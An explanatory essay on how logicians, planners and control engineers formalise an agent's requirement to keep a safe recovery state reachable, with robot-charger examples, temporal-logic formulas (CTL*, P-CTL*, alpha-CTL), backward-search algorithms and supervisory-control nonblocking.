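# Keeping a safe state reachable while an AI agent pursues other goals

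## What it means to keep a way back

A return requirement allows an agent, such as a robot, a machine controller or a piece of software, to pursue its task only through states from which it could still get back to a named safe state, called its recovery state. For example, a cleaning robot may go anywhere from which it can still reach its charger, but it doesn't have to return to it, even at the end of the shift. Logicians, control engineers and roboticists have each worked out versions of this idea, mostly for their own purposes and under their own names.

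People do the same thing without naming it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, mention skiers who avoid going down into a valley with no lift back up. They also describe a novice flying a radio-controlled helicopter, who stays low enough that it would land safely if shut down. Similarly, a traveller who is unsure of her dates and books a refundable room can cancel before the deadline and get her money back.

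These people care about what they could still do from a place, not whether the place itself is bad. The valley, for example, may be the prettiest on the mountain. Whether they have a way back depends on skill and time as well as location. A pilot who has learned to land from thirty metres has a way back from that height, but a novice does not. The traveller loses her way back at midnight on the deadline, even though she has done nothing. She probably also paid more to have it, since refundable rates tend to be higher.

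### States, actions and dead ends

A state describes everything that affects what can happen next. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a textbook chapter on planning from artint.info, gives the example of a delivery robot whose state includes where it is, whether it is carrying coffee and whether anyone still wants coffee. An action takes the agent from one state to another. If the current state and the action together determine the result, the action is deterministic, and the textbook defines it as a partial function from states to states. The function is partial because some actions are impossible in some states, such as picking up a parcel that is in another room.

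Real actions often have more than one possible outcome. A nondeterministic action has several possible outcomes with no probabilities attached. For example, when a robot pushes a door, the door may open or stick. A Markov decision process attaches probabilities to the outcomes of every action. It is the usual model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward which actions to take.

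A path is a sequence of states in which an available action leads from each state to the next, and a state is reachable from another if a path leads to it. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. The agent normally runs a policy for its task. A return policy is one that would take the agent to the recovery state if someone switched the policy on now. A dead end is a state from which the recovery state is not reachable. An agent in a dead end may still have many actions available, and may even finish its task there.

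In some environments, an agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel call a Markov decision process "ergodic" if every state can be reached from every other under a suitable policy, which means that every policy already meets the return requirement. They object that most methods for exploring unfamiliar surroundings treated ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, when most physical systems lack it. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot fly home.

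### Three neighbouring demands

The return requirement is easy to confuse with some more familiar demands, and the example of a robot in a small building helps distinguish them. Ordinary doors connect the charging room to the hall, the hall to the kitchen, the hall to the workshop, and the yard to the shed. A fire door leads from the workshop out to the yard and locks behind the robot when it goes through. The robot's recovery state is the charging room.

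The requirement to keep a way back and the requirement never to enter a bad state don't imply each other. If the building contains nothing harmful, a robot that goes through the fire door enters no bad state, but it breaks the return requirement because it can never get back to its charger. If the kitchen floor is wet and off limits, a robot that drives into the kitchen and out again enters a bad state but keeps its way back throughout. A designer will usually want both requirements.

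Ending in a safe state is also different from keeping a way back. If the shed counts as a safe place to park overnight, the robot can end its day safely there but be permanently cut off from the charger. It could also have a way home from every place it passes through and still finish in the wet kitchen, where it should not be. The two requirements are closer if the safe final state is the charging room, because at every point on a completed trip that ends there, the rest of the trip is a way back.

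The third candidate is returning regularly. This one is stronger than the return requirement. If every run that the robot's program allows comes back to the charging room again and again, then no state in any of those runs can be a dead end. But a robot can keep its way back forever and never use it. (A record of regular returns is something else, and much weaker. Hourly visits to the charger for a month are no obstacle to going through the fire door on the first of the next month.)

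Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, gave the distinction an exact form, for computing systems in general. He calls the property "always possibly $P$", where $P$ is the condition that the system must be able to bring about. Take any allowed run of the system and cut it off at any point, leaving a finite beginning $\rho$. The property holds if

$$\forall \rho \; \exists \tau : \; \rho\cdot\tau \text{ is an allowed run, and } P \text{ holds at some point in } \tau .$$

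This means that whatever has happened so far, some allowed continuation $\tau$ makes $P$ true. His example is a pair of counters, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0. Each step either moves $x$ up or down by one or, if $x$ is 0, moves $y$ up or down by one. At every point, $y$ can still reach 17. From $x=5$, $y=3$, five steps bring $x$ to 0 and fourteen more bring $y$ to 17. Yet in a run where $x$ climbs forever, $y$ never moves.

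Engineers who specify software mostly work with two other kinds of property: safety (something bad never happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). They tend to write these in linear-time temporal logic, where a system satisfies a formula if each of its possible runs does. Lamport points out that no formula of that logic means "always possibly $P$". Suppose one did mean "the robot can always get to the charger". A robot that may either go to the charger or wait in the hall forever would satisfy it, so each of its runs would too, including the one where it waits forever. If the charging-room door were then wedged shut, that would be the only run left. The system would still satisfy the formula, even though the robot could no longer reach its charger. Branching-time logics avoid this problem because their formulas can refer to all the continuations open from a state.

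For an agent, we also have to choose which continuations count as allowed. Here they include everything the robot could do with any of its actions, even those that only a return policy would choose. The robot therefore still satisfies the return requirement if its task policy has it wait in the hall all day.

*Proving What's Possible* (2026), a post by the formal-methods consultant Hillel Wayne in the newsletter Computer Things, gives a more everyday example: a man cannot shut down his computer because the system preferences window keeps interrupting the shutdown. A shutdown should be possible from any state the machine reaches, but hardly anyone wants a guarantee that it will keep happening. Wayne adds that the two specification tools he mainly uses, Alloy and TLA+, have no built-in way to state such a property. He can test whether a single state is reachable by having the tool check that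 it never occurs and hoping for a counterexample, but this does not work for "always possible" properties.

Lamport asks what good it is to know that something might happen, and answers that proving a possibility is a sanity check on the mathematical model of a system but tells an engineer little about the system itself. The return requirement is more useful when the agent or an operator chooses what happens next, because then "it could go home" means that someone can make it go home. Lamport's warning about models still applies, though. If the drawing of the building shows the fire door as an ordinary door, a proof that the robot can always get back applies only to the drawing and may not hold in the building.

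### Goals to reach and conditions to keep

In planning terms, keeping a way back is a maintenance goal. *Initial States and Goals*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, defines a maintenance goal as a proposition that must be true in every state the agent passes through, and an achievement goal as one that must be true in the final state. For example, staying off a wet floor is a maintenance goal, while delivering coffee is an achievement goal.

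Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, use a Mars rover as their running example. Its achievement goals are tasks such as measuring a rock. Its maintenance goal is to keep enough charge to return to base from wherever it travels. They define a maintenance goal by four parts: the context in which it applies, the condition to maintain, a condition under which the goal has served its purpose, and one under which it has failed. In one version, the rover keeps its battery above 30% whenever it is away from base, until no priority science targets remain or the battery stops working.

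Agents can pursue such a goal reactively or proactively. A reactive agent waits until the condition is false and then adopts an achievement goal to restore it. For example, the rover goes to recharge after its charge drops below the line. A proactive agent predicts that the condition will become false and acts beforehand, perhaps by cutting back its activity. Harland and colleagues accept that these predictions will be imperfect and extend only so far into the future. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, reported that almost all platforms for programming agents of this type supported only the reactive kind.

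The reactive kind is fine for many conditions. A room that has got too cold, for example, can be warmed up again. But once the rover can no longer reach its base, nothing it does can restore that ability. If some action could, the base would have been reachable all along through that action. The rover can charge from the sun, so a low battery far from base is not a dead end if waiting for daylight would work. A reactive agent therefore cannot monitor the return requirement directly. It has to monitor a stand-in condition, such as the 30% line, that fails earlier, while there is still time to act.

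In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared reactive and proactive maintenance goals in simulation. A rover moved on a 20 by 20 grid with a charging depot in the centre. Each move used one unit of charge, and the battery held 40. The reactive goal was to keep the charge above 20, and the proactive goal was to keep it above the number of moves needed to get back to the depot from the current cell.

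Twenty units are exactly enough to bring the rover home from the farthest corner, which is ten cells across and ten cells up from the centre. This threshold is wasteful when the rover is closer. A rover right beside the depot needs only one unit to return, but if it has 20 left, the simplest reactive scheme still makes it recharge before doing anything else. Wu and colleagues gave the rover up to 15 places to visit and averaged the results over 100 runs. The proactive versions used less battery than the reactive ones, and a scheduler that searched ahead through simulated futures beat an older method whichever rule it used. All the versions could visit all their targets, so the experiment measures how much a cruder rule hinders the task but provides little evidence about which rule strands fewer rovers.

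### Searching backwards from the charger

For a known map with deterministic actions, finding the states that have a way back is a short calculation. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, define it as an operation that one repeats. Begin with the recovery set, here just the charging room. Add every state from which a single action leads into the set. Do it again with the larger set, and stop when a round adds nothing. In symbols, with $f(s,a)$ for the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$,

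$$R_0 = \text{recovery set}, \qquad R_{n+1} = R_n \cup \{\, s : f(s,a) \in R_n \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

On the building the search goes as follows.

| Place | Doors lead to | Round in which the search marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Charging room | hall | 0 |
| Hall | charging room, kitchen, workshop | 1 |
| Kitchen | hall | 2 |
| Workshop | hall, yard (fire door) | 2 |
| Yard | shed | never |
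| Shed | yard | never |

In round 3 the only places left are the yard and the shed, which lead only to each other, so the search stops. A search forwards from the charging room would have found all six places, though only four of them have a way back.

Although the requirement is about possible futures, a controller can enforce it one step at a time by forbidding every step from a marked place to an unmarked one. In this example, the only such step is through the fire door. The rule never leaves the robot stuck, because each marked place outside the charging room has a door to a place with a lower round number, and following the numbers down is a return policy. The rule also forbids no more than it must, since any step to an unmarked place breaks the requirement at once. If the robot starts in the shed, no rule will help. Lamport uses the same numbering to prove that his method, given enough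 ordinary reasoning about single steps, can establish every true property of this type. He labels each state with the least number of steps in which $P$ can become true, and considers runs in which every step lowers the label.

How much the rule limits a robot depends on its task. The rule doesn't affect deliveries to the kitchen, but it prevents the robot from taking a parcel to the shed, so someone has to give up that delivery or change the building.

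Suppose they add an ordinary door between the shed and the kitchen. The search now marks the shed in round 3 and the yard in round 4, so the robot may use the fire door, even though that door still locks behind it. The robot can take a step it cannot directly undo as long as another route leads home. The search therefore has to check the whole map rather than just list the one-way doors.

Suppose next that the shed contains solvents and the robot must keep out. The only way home from the yard is through the shed, which is now forbidden. Turchetta and colleagues allow a state only if it is safe, the robot can reach it, and the robot can return from it through other safe states. This rules out the yard again, and therefore the fire door.

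A second charger in the shed of the original building would change the result. The recovery set would then have two members, and the search would mark every place, so the robot would be allowed to use the fire door, after which it would never return to the charging room. This is fine if the requirement was only meant to keep the battery charged. But if the charging room mattered because a technician sits there, the designer has specified the wrong recovery set, and the search will not reveal the mistake.

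The same method handles the battery, once the state includes the charge. If going through a door uses one unit, then in the original building the robot has a way back from the kitchen with two units left, but with one unit left it is at a dead end, although the kitchen looked harmless when we ignored charge. With the extra door between shed and kitchen, and no solvents, the robot needs five units in the workshop before it may use the fire door, because going through takes one and the long way home takes four. The grid of Wu and colleagues has 400 cells and 41 possible levels of charge, which makes 16,400 states, still a small search. The search marks a state as having a way back exactly when the charge is at least the number of moves to the depot. Their proactive rule is the same condition with one unit to spare.

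All of this assumes that each door leads where the map shows, so the robot is guaranteed to get home if it follows a path there. If a door may stick or a wheel may slip, a path home shows only that return is possible. Determining whether return is guaranteed, or has some stated probability, takes a different calculation.

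## A robot that must always be able to get back to its charger

*Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies* (Baral and Zhao, 2006) describes a goal in which a robot has to reach a destination and, all along the way, must be able to make a new policy, if necessary, that guarantees reaching a recharging station. In the paper's notation, $q$ means that the robot is at the destination and $p$ means that it is at a place with a recharging station, so $p$ marks the recovery state.

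The paper spends only a few lines on this goal, which is one of several examples of what its language for robot goals could express and older languages could not. The phrase "could always get back" leaves some things open, such as whether the way back belongs to the plan the robot is following or to some other plan, and the language has separate symbols for these possibilities. The printed formula also differs from the paper's description of the goal in words, in a way that could leave a robot stranded.

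### Symbols for time, luck and choice

The language is a temporal logic, so its formulas describe paths. Paths here never end: a robot that has stopped for good repeats its last state forever, using an action that changes nothing. Four operators describe what happens along a single path. "Next", $\bigcirc p$, means that $p$ is true one step from now. "Always", $\Box p$, means that $p$ is true now and at every later step. "Eventually", $\Diamond p$, means that $p$ is true now or at some later step. "Until", $r\,U\,q$, links two conditions, and is true at step $j$ if

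$$\exists k \ge j:\; q \text{ is true at step } k, \text{ and } r \text{ is true at every step } i \text{ with } j \le i < k .$$

So $q$ must be true at some step $k$, and $r$ must be true at every step before $k$. At step $k$, $r$ may be false.

Many paths may lead on from a state. $A$ in front of a formula means that it is true of all of them, and $E$ means that it is true of at least one. These two path quantifiers and the four operators, together with "and", "or" and "not", make up the branching-time logic CTL\*. Zhao (2010), in *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, uses it for a robot that travels to a position $B$ and must have a charging station within two steps of every point on its route:

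$$(p \lor E\bigcirc p \lor E\bigcirc E\bigcirc p)\; U\; \text{at } B .$$

The station doesn't have to lie on the route itself, which is why the formula needs $E$.

This is enough if every action is deterministic, because the robot can take any path that exists. When actions are nondeterministic, chance determines part of the path, and CTL\* cannot distinguish the robot's choices from chance. Zhao proves this with two small worlds. In one, the agent has two actions, which lead with certainty to different places. In the other, it has a single action that may lead to either place. Both worlds contain the same paths, so the same CTL\* formulas are true in both, although only the first agent can decide where it ends up.

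Baral and Zhao therefore added more quantifiers, in two rounds. They introduced $A_\pi$ and $E_\pi$ in *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, two years before the charger goal. These work like $A$ and $E$ but cover only the paths that could happen while the robot follows its current policy, $\pi$. Adding them to CTL\* gives π-CTL\*. The second round added $EP$, "there is a policy such that", and $AP$, "for every policy", which gives P-CTL\*. Inside a formula that begins with $EP$, the symbols $A_\pi$ and $E_\pi$ refer to the newly chosen policy instead of the one the robot is running, so the formula can mention a way home that the robot never takes.

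### Three formulas for "can always get back"

With these symbols there are at least three ways to write the return requirement. All of them begin with $A_\pi\Box$, which means "at every state the robot might enter under its current policy". They differ in what must be true there:

$$A_\pi\Box\, E\Diamond p \qquad\quad A_\pi\Box\, E_\pi\Diamond p \qquad\quad A_\pi\Box\,(EP\, A_\pi\Diamond p)$$

From left to right, these mean that some path in the world leads back, that the robot's current policy may lead back, and that some policy, perhaps a different one, would guarantee return. For example, a robot might be in the hall outside its charging room, where the door either always opens or may stick on any push.

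| Door | Robot's policy | Some path leads back | Current policy may lead back | Some policy guarantees return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens | Drive to the charger | true | true | true |
| Always opens | Wait in the hall forever | true | false | true |
| May stick | Push until the door opens | true | true | false |
| May stick | Wait in the hall forever | true | false | false |

$A_\pi\Box E\Diamond p$ expresses possible return. It is true in every row because there is always a path on which the door opens. $A_\pi\Box E_\pi\Diamond p$ doesn't match the return requirement, because it is false for a robot that waits beside a good door and true for one that depends on a bad door. Only the values in the right-hand column depend on the door but not on what the robot is doing. That column expresses guaranteed return, as an option that the robot need not use.

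Planning researchers know the formula in the middle as strong cyclic planning. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2011) describes the usual kinds of plan for reaching a goal when actions can fail. A weak plan reaches the goal in some of its possible executions, $E_\pi\Diamond p$, and a strong plan reaches it in all of them, $A_\pi\Diamond p$. Strong plans often don't exist, and weak ones depend on luck. A strong cyclic plan is a compromise in which every partial execution can still be extended to one that reaches the goal. For example, a robot might keep trying to pick up an object until it succeeds. It would go on forever only if every attempt failed, and Pistore and Vardi write that people usually accept failure in such a case.

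They also describe the grades as a game in which a hostile player picks the outcomes of actions to make the plan fail and a friendly player picks them to make it succeed. If only the hostile player moves, the plan has to be strong to succeed. If only the friendly player moves, a weak plan is enough. If the hostile player moves for a while and then permanently hands over to the friendly player, the plan has to be strong cyclic. When the goal is to reach a state, every longer sequence of turns reduces to one of these three grades. The players choose only outcomes and can't change the plan, so the game grades the plan the robot is following, not a return policy that nobody has switched on.

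### Two buildings that π-CTL\* cannot tell apart

Baral and Zhao show that we can't avoid quantifying over policies, even though it makes a logic more complicated. They credit their argument to the logician Vladimir Lifschitz. It uses two diagrams with two states each, which we can picture as two buildings.

In both buildings, the robot is in the hall and the charger is in the next room. The robot can push the door, which may open and let it through or stick and leave it in the hall. Only the first building also has a button that always opens the door. In both, the robot's policy is to push the door, and once it is in the charging room it stays there.

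The policy of pressing the button guarantees return in the first building, but no policy guarantees it in the second. So $A_\pi\Box(EP\,A_\pi\Diamond p)$ is true of the first robot and false of the second.

The robot has the same possible paths in both buildings. It can stay in the hall for any number of steps and then enter the charging room, or it can stay in the hall forever. The button in the first building adds no new paths, because it only gives the robot another way to make a move that a lucky push can already make. The robot's policy never uses the button, so the paths under that policy are also the same in both buildings.

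Every formula of π-CTL\* is built from facts about single states, using quantifiers over these two sets of paths. The simplest formulas have the same truth value in both buildings because the same facts hold at their states. If all formulas up to some depth agree in this way, then a formula one level deeper also agrees, because it applies its operators or quantifiers to the same paths. By induction, every formula of π-CTL\* has the same truth value in both buildings. The return requirement is true in one building and false in the other, so π-CTL\* cannot express it.

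Baral and Zhao applied the argument to a different goal. The robot's policy must guarantee $p$ if any policy can, and otherwise must always keep $p$ reachable. The pushing robot meets this goal in the building without a button but not in the one with a button.

### The formula they printed

For the charger goal, the 2006 paper gives

$$A_\pi\Box\big((EP\,A_\pi\Diamond p)\; U\; q\big),$$

and Zhao's thesis repeats it unchanged. The part in brackets is guaranteed return. Call it $g$, so that along every path the robot may take, $\Box(g\,U\,q)$ must be true.

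The definition of "until" requires $g$ to be true at each step before the robot reaches $q$, but not at $q$ itself. Suppose the destination is a yard whose only exit is a fire door that locks behind the robot. At every point up to the door, some policy would be certain to take the robot home. The robot then enters the yard and stays there, unable to return. From then on, $q$ is true at every step, so $g\,U\,q$ is too, and the robot has satisfied the formula.

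The outer $\Box$ also has the odd effect of rejecting a robot that delivers its parcel, drives home and stays on its charger, while accepting one that is stranded at its destination forever. $\Box(g\,U\,q)$ is equivalent to $\Box\Diamond q \land \Box(g \lor q)$, which means that the robot must be at its destination infinitely often and must have a guaranteed return whenever it is anywhere else. The robot that stays on its charger fails the first condition, while the stranded robot meets both because it never leaves the destination.

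Removing the $\Box$ would allow the round trip, but the robot could still be stranded on arrival. Zhao's CTL\* formula for the two-step charging station has the same gap at $B$. Perhaps Baral and Zhao meant it that way, since "all along the path" may or may not include the end of the path, and a robot whose work is over at the destination has no more use for a charger. If the robot has to work again tomorrow, a better formula is

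$$A_\pi\Box\,(EP\,A_\pi\Diamond p)\;\land\; A_\pi\Diamond q .$$

This formula requires both that the robot reach its destination and that it have a guaranteed way back to the charger from every state it visits, including the destination and anywhere it goes afterwards. If there is no guaranteed way back from the destination, no policy satisfies the formula, and the designer learns about the conflict before the robot sets out.

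### Ten units of charge

This example shows how much each version limits the task. A robot starts at its charger, at one end of a corridor, with 10 units of charge. Moving one cell uses 1 unit, or 2 if the wheels slip, and the robot can't predict when they will. Waiting uses no charge. If the robot runs out of charge, it can never move again. How far away can the destination be if the robot must be certain to arrive?

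Without a return requirement, the robot only needs enough charge to reach its destination if it slips on every move. For a destination $d$ cells away, this means $2d \le 10$, so it can go 5 cells. If it must also be possible for the robot to return, it needs one more unit per cell for a trip home without slips, so $2d + d \le 10$ and it can go 3 cells. To guarantee its return, it must allow for slipping on every move home too, so $2d + 2d \le 10$ and it can go only 2 cells. As the battery gets bigger, the three ranges approach a half, a third and a quarter of the charge. Requiring a guaranteed return therefore roughly halves the distance the robot can be sure of covering.

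A possible return requires less energy in reserve but gives the robot little protection here. Suppose the robot slips on all three moves to cell 3 and arrives with 4 units. A lucky trip home would take 3, so it still has a possible return. It sets off, slips twice, and runs out of energy at cell 1, even though it had a possible return all the way out. A robot with a guaranteed return keeps it as it heads home. If it is at cell $x$ with at least $2x$ units and moves one cell towards home, it has at least $2x-2$ left, which is enough for the worst case from there.

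The printed formula would also allow the trip to cell 3. The robot reaches cell 2 with at least 6 units and needs at most 4 to get home from there, so its return is guaranteed from every cell before the destination. At cell 3, it may have only 4 units left for a trip home that could use 6. The stricter formula stops it at cell 2.

Under guaranteed return, the robot can still try for cell 3, but it can no longer be sure of reaching it on any given trip. It may move outwards only if a slip would still leave it enough charge to get home. At cell 2 it therefore needs at least 8 units, because a slip would bring it to cell 3 with 6, exactly enough for the worst trip home. It has 8 units at cell 2 only if neither of its first two moves slipped. In that case it goes on, and otherwise it turns back, recharges and tries again. If each move had an independent 50% chance of slipping, a quarter of trips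 would reach cell 3.

This robot satisfies $A_\pi\Box(EP\,A_\pi\Diamond p) \land A_\pi\Box E_\pi\Diamond q$. It has a strong cyclic plan for the destination and a guaranteed way back to the charger at every point. Turning back early enough also adds one cell to the range in the other two cases.

| Return requirement | Farthest destination with arrival certain | Farthest destination the robot can keep attempting |
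|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cells | 6 cells |
| Possible return | 3 cells | 4 cells |
| Guaranteed return | 2 cells | 3 cells |

"Keep attempting" means that the robot never enters a state from which it can no longer reach its target. Even with no return requirement, a robot trying for cell 6 has to go back to its charger after an early slip, because it might otherwise run out of charge on the way, so the task itself requires the robot to keep the charger within reach.

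The retrying policy needs only the robot's cell and charge, because a low charge is enough to show that the robot is on its way home. Some tasks require more information. Zhao gives an errand in which the agent must visit one place and then another, and passes through the same state twice, needing a different action each time. No policy that maps each state to one action can complete this errand, so he also defines versions of the logics whose policies depend on the whole history. A return policy doesn't need the history because it has only one destination.

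### When no policy can promise a return

Guaranteed return is sometimes more than any robot can have. If the charging-room door may stick at every push, no policy guarantees getting back in, so the strict requirement would keep the robot in the charging room forever. A designer who is willing to assume that the door will open in the end can write

$$A_\pi\Box\,(EP\,A_\pi\Box E_\pi\Diamond p),$$

which means that at every state some policy would never run out of chances to return. Baral and Zhao use the part in brackets as a building block for other goals. As a return requirement it lets the robot out past a sticky door, but it still stops the robot from going out through a door whose lock might jam for good. Possible return would allow both.

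This weaker formula doesn't help the corridor robot. Each move uses charge that it can't replace until it is home, so it can't keep trying indefinitely. A policy that always leaves it some chance of getting home must therefore also get it home whatever happens. The assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed is useful only where failed attempts use few resources.

The demand can also be relaxed by requiring the robot to secure its return only where some policy could secure it, but this can let the robot throw away its chance of returning. Baral and Zhao give an example using the goal $A_\pi\Box(EP\,A_\pi\Diamond p \Rightarrow A_\pi\Diamond p)$, which says that wherever some policy guarantees $p$, the agent's policy must guarantee it too. The agent starts in a state where no policy guarantees $p$. One action leads either to a state from which $p$ is certain or to a state from which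 there is only a chance of it. Another action leads to a dead end. A policy that chooses the dead end satisfies the goal, because the agent never enters a state where some policy guarantees $p$.

Baral and Zhao rule that policy out by adding similar conditions for strong cyclic and weak plans. Of the five policies they compare, only the most sensible one meets all three conditions, and they treat the combination as one formal meaning of "trying one's best" to reach $p$. The unconditional return requirement doesn't need these added conditions. If the robot starts without a guaranteed return, no policy meets the requirement, and someone has to decide what to do.

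### The same demand in other languages

In 2002, Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso proposed a goal language that uses words instead of most of these symbols. A designer writes goals such as DoReach, TryReach and DoMaint, and joins them with words such as Then, Fail and Repeat. Baral and Zhao, who proposed a rival language, translated several of these into π-CTL\*. DoReach $p$ becomes $A_\pi\Diamond p$, which calls for a strong plan, and TryReach $p$ becomes $A_\pi\Box E_\pi\Diamond p$, which calls for a strong cyclic one. Both formulas describe the plan the robot is following. DoMaint sets a maintenance goal, but its condition has to be a plain fact about the state, such as "the floor is dry", so it can't be "a return is available".

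The language's closest equivalent is probably a fallback, such as `TryReach destination Fail DoReach charger`. This is intended to mean that the robot goes to the charger once it becomes clear that it can't reach the destination. But if it does reach the destination, it doesn't have to return, so it could again be stranded there. Baral and Zhao found other faults with the language, including that `TryMaint` and `DoMaint` mean the same thing when used alone, but they called the paper a pioneer for raising the problem of goals under nondeterminism.

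Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed for games, can already quantify over policies. It has a formula for "this player can make sure of $p$, whatever the other players do". To apply it to a robot, one treats bad luck as an opponent who decides when the wheels slip. Guaranteed return then means that the robot can make sure of reaching the charger. Zhao sketches such a translation, which needs extra states for the opponent's moves. He objects that ATL doesn't separate all the paths in a world from the paths that follow a policy, though he allows that it might still be able to represent the goals of P-CTL\*. The objection seems minor for the return requirement, which concerns what the robot can make sure of at each state.

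All these logics can be used to check an existing policy. Pereira and de Barros, in *Planning under Uncertainty for Extended Reachability Goals*, wanted a logic that a program could use to work out the policy. They start by imagining a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner that plans its route so that a recharging station is always close by when its battery is weak. In their formal example, a robot must reach a goal while passing only through states from which it is certain to be able to get to a station in at most two steps.

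CTL, a restricted form of CTL\*, gives the wrong answer for this example whether one applies it to the whole map or only to the part that the robot's policy uses. On the whole map, "on all next steps" covers every action the robot could take, so a bad action can make a state fail the test even when the robot has a good one there. The part that the policy uses may not include the station, because the robot doesn't plan to visit it. Pereira and de Barros therefore changed what "next" means. In their logic, α-CTL, the formula "all-next $\varphi$" is true in a state if there is some action whose every outcome satisfies $\varphi$. The choice of action is now part of each step, so the part of the formula about the charger can use different actions from the part about the task, and the logic needs no separate symbol for policies.

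### Finding the states with a guaranteed return

The α-CTL definition leads directly to a calculation. It is the backward search from the charger again, with a stricter test for adding a state. Write $T(s,a)$ for the set of states to which action $a$ may lead from $s$. The search starts from the recovery set, $W_0$, and repeats

$$W_{n+1} = W_n \cup \{\, s : \emptyset \ne T(s,a) \subseteq W_n \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

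until a round adds nothing. A state now joins only if some action has all its outcomes inside the set, whereas a search for possible return asks only that one outcome be inside. In the corridor, the strict search marks cell $x$ if the robot has at least $2x$ units there, and the looser one marks it with $x$ units.

A controller can again enforce the result one step at a time, by forbidding any action that could lead outside the marked set. This works well for guaranteed return, because every marked state away from the charger has at least one permitted action, the one that caused it to be marked. For possible return, the same rule can give absurd results. At cell 2 with 2 units left, the corridor robot could get home with luck, but the controller forbids the only move that could take it there, because a slip would leave the robot at cell 1 with no charge, which is outside the marked set.

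Pereira and de Barros built a planner on the logic and proved that it fails only if the problem has no solution. A designer could use it to find a policy that reaches the goal while keeping a guaranteed return to the charger. Their "until", like Baral and Zhao's, does not require the path condition to hold in the goal state, so the designer should define the target as "at the destination, with a guaranteed return".

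*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (dos Santos, de Barros and colleagues, 2025) presents PACTL-XR, the newest planner of this family. The planner accepts a target and a condition to keep along the way, and can look for weak, strong or strong cyclic policies. To find strong cyclic policies, it collects the states from which some sequence of outcomes leads to the target, discards the actions that might lead out of that collection, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

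The logic allows any temporal formula as the condition that must hold along the way, but this planner accepts only plain facts about each state, so it can't use "a return is guaranteed from here" directly. One workaround would be to run the strict search first, label every state it marks, and give the planner that label as an ordinary fact.

Dos Santos and colleagues tested something similar. They gave the planner a condition containing knowledge about dead ends, which allowed it to skip the second phase, and ran it on four sets of test problems. A task earned one point if the planner solved it within a second, and less the longer it took, up to a limit of half an hour. On the set called Island, the added condition raised the planner's score from 27.46 to 28.97. PR2, a leading planner that can't accept such conditions, scored 30 on Island and had or tied for the best score on all four sets.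 An older planner, PRP, solved only two-thirds of the Island tasks and scored 16.69. The result suggests that marking dead ends in advance can save planning time. However, the dead ends in this test were states from which the robot could no longer finish its task, so the test didn't measure the effect of protecting a separate way home.

All these searches are fairly quick on a map that lists every state, but the number of states grows rapidly. A world described by twenty yes-or-no facts already has over a million states, and each further fact doubles the number. Zhao studied the problem for worlds described in this compact way, by a list of actions with their conditions and effects. By turning a known two-player game into a planning problem, he proved that deciding whether any policy satisfies a π-CTL\* goal is then EXPTIME-hard. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with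 the length of the description. The result also holds for P-CTL\*. The version of PACTL-XR used in the tests reduces the difficulty by handling large sets of states as single logical formulas.

The corridor robot also has an advantage over many machines, because nothing happens to it while it waits. Baral and Zhao noted that changes the agent doesn't cause might need their own path quantifiers. By then, control engineers had spent years working on machines with events the controller can't prevent.

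## A factory controller that must never block the line

A factory controller can hold back a robot arm, but it can't stop a drill from breaking or a customer from pressing a button. In 1987, the control engineers Ramadge and Wonham laid the foundations of supervisory control, a theory of such controllers. The theory includes a return requirement, called nonblocking, and a way to compute the controller that meets it while interfering with the factory as little as possible.

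### A supervisor that can only forbid

The theory calls the uncontrolled factory the plant. Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, describe a plant by five components:

$$G=(X,\;x_0,\;X_m,\;E,\;\delta).$$

$X$ is a finite set of states, and $x_0$ is the plant's starting state. $E$ is the set of events, and $\delta$ gives the state that each event leads to from each state where it can occur. $X_m$ is the set of marked states, which the designer chooses to show that the plant has completed a task. In a factory, the marked state is often the idle one, where the product is finished and every machine has returned to its starting state.

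The designer also divides the events into controllable ones, such as starting a motor, and uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. After each event, a supervisor decides which events to allow next, and it must always allow the uncontrollable ones. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can forbid things but can't make things happen. If the supervisor allows several events, the plant determines which one occurs, and the theory doesn't model how.

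The main example is a coffee machine with two states, idle and busy. The machine becomes busy when a customer presses the button, which is an uncontrollable event. It can then grind and brew any number of times until it pours the coffee and becomes idle again. Without a supervisor, it might brew before grinding or pour an empty cup.

The designer wants to allow only two recipes: one grind followed by two brews, or two grinds followed by three brews. After the button press, the supervisor allows only grinding. After one grind, it allows either another grind or a brew, so the machine's next action determines the recipe. The supervisor allows pouring only once a recipe is complete. If grinding were uncontrollable, no supervisor could enforce these recipes, because it could not prevent a third grind.

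### Nonblocking as a return requirement

A supervisor $S$ is nonblocking if every sequence of events that can happen under it has a continuation that ends in a marked state. In the notation of the field,

$$\overline{L_m(S/G)} = L(S/G).$$

$L(S/G)$ is the set of finite event sequences that the plant can produce under the supervisor, and $L_m(S/G)$ contains those that end in a marked state. The bar adds every beginning of those sequences. Ehlers and colleagues show that the equation holds exactly when the controlled plant has a path to a marked state from every state it can reach. Nonblocking is therefore the return requirement with the marked states as the recovery state, and has the same form as Lamport's "always possibly".

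The requirement excludes two kinds of failure. In a deadlock, the plant is in an unmarked state and no event can happen. In a livelock, events keep happening, but the plant can't leave a group of unmarked states.

Nonblocking means only that a return is always possible. The coffee machine without recipes is nonblocking because it can always pour, but it might grind forever. The return may also depend on uncontrollable events, such as a machine finishing its job, but no uncontrollable event may leave the plant in a dead end. Strong cyclic plans are similar in that the goal must stay reachable after every outcome, though reaching it may depend on favorable outcomes.

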